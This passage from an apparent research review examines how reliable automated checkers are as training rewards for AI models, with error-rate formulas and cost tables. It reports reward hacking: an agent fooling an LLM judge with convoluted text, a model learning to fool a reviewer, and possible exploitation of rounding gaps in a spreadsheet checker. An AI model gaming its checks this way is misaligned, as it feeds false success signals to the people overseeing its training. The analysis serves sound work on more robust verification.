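Developers can look for such faults before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers designed to fool checkers for mathematics, structured data and code. He warns that "stricter is not always better", since a strict checker may reject valid formats, but his comparison of two mathematical checkers doesn't show this happening. The stricter one accepted 40 of 100 answers and the other accepted 50, and the ten extra answers that the stricter one rejected were all wrong.

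#### Evidence on files and agents

Most of this evidence concerns short mathematical answers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no training studies that examined checkers for agents' work.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that when its checker was used as a reward, an agent learned to fool the checker's LLM judge with increasingly complex text. Adding a style check stopped this. The example is useful but limited evidence, because it is not a controlled comparison of checkers.

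Chi and colleagues trained a model on 5,928 spreadsheet tasks. The checker gave a reward only if every cell in the target area matched the reference after rounding numbers to two decimals. Training raised the share of benchmark tasks solved from 19.3% to 23.4%. The paper's summary reports a larger rise, from 12.0%, which includes the benefit of better tools.

The study doesn't measure the checker's errors, but the checker's rules could let some wrong answers pass. If a spreadsheet stores percentages as fractions, 0.101 and 0.104 both round to 0.10, so 10.4% would pass when the answer is 10.1%. The checker would also miss damage outside the target area. A model could learn to exploit either gap, although the study doesn't report that this happened.

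### A strict check, then a review of the rejections

Both second checks in the mathematical studies use the same order as TheAgentCompany's keyword search and LLM judge: a fast check comes first, and a slower reviewer examines only the rejections. The reviewer can be a person or a language model. If FN₂ and FP₂ are the reviewer's error rates on the rejected files, the combined rates are:

```
overall FN = FN₁ × FN₂
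overall FP = FP₁ + (1 − FP₁) × FP₂
```

The overall false-positive rate can't fall below the first check's rate, FP₁, because the reviewer never sees the files that passed that check. It rises above FP₁ if the reviewer accepts any wrong files.

Suppose the accounting firm adds a reviewer to its strict checker, and the reviewer rejects 10% of the correct files it sees and accepts 3% of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate falls from 15% to 1.5%, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4%. With the original costs of £10 and £100, and leaving out the cost of the reviews:

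| Correct files (p) | Strict checker alone | With the reviewer | Files to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £1.45 | £0.53 | 23% |
| 50% | £1.25 | £2.06 | 57% |

The reviewer saves money with the good agent but not with the weak one, because most of the weak agent's rejected files really are wrong and the reviewer could make an expensive mistake on each of them.

A mediocre reviewer can still help in training. The language model that produced Huang and colleagues' 2.3-point gain recovered only about half of the wrongly rejected answers in a test on the same dataset, and about 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The fine-tuned reviewer that the trained model learned to fool was more accurate than this one, so accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough for choosing a reviewer. Another reviewer, which gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of being fooled during training.

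Reviewing rejections makes sense when the first check's passes are reliable, but incomplete checks often pass faulty work. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), public tests for programming tasks caught 82–91% of the faulty programs and passed the rest. A checker that tests only a CSV file's columns and row count can similarly pass a file with wrong values, so its passes need closer review than its rejections.

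In training, occasionally checking every answer with a perfect checker can limit the damage from false positives. When Egashira and colleagues did this at every tenth step, the models that had stopped improving too early mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and in most cases the models kept producing the text that triggered the fault.
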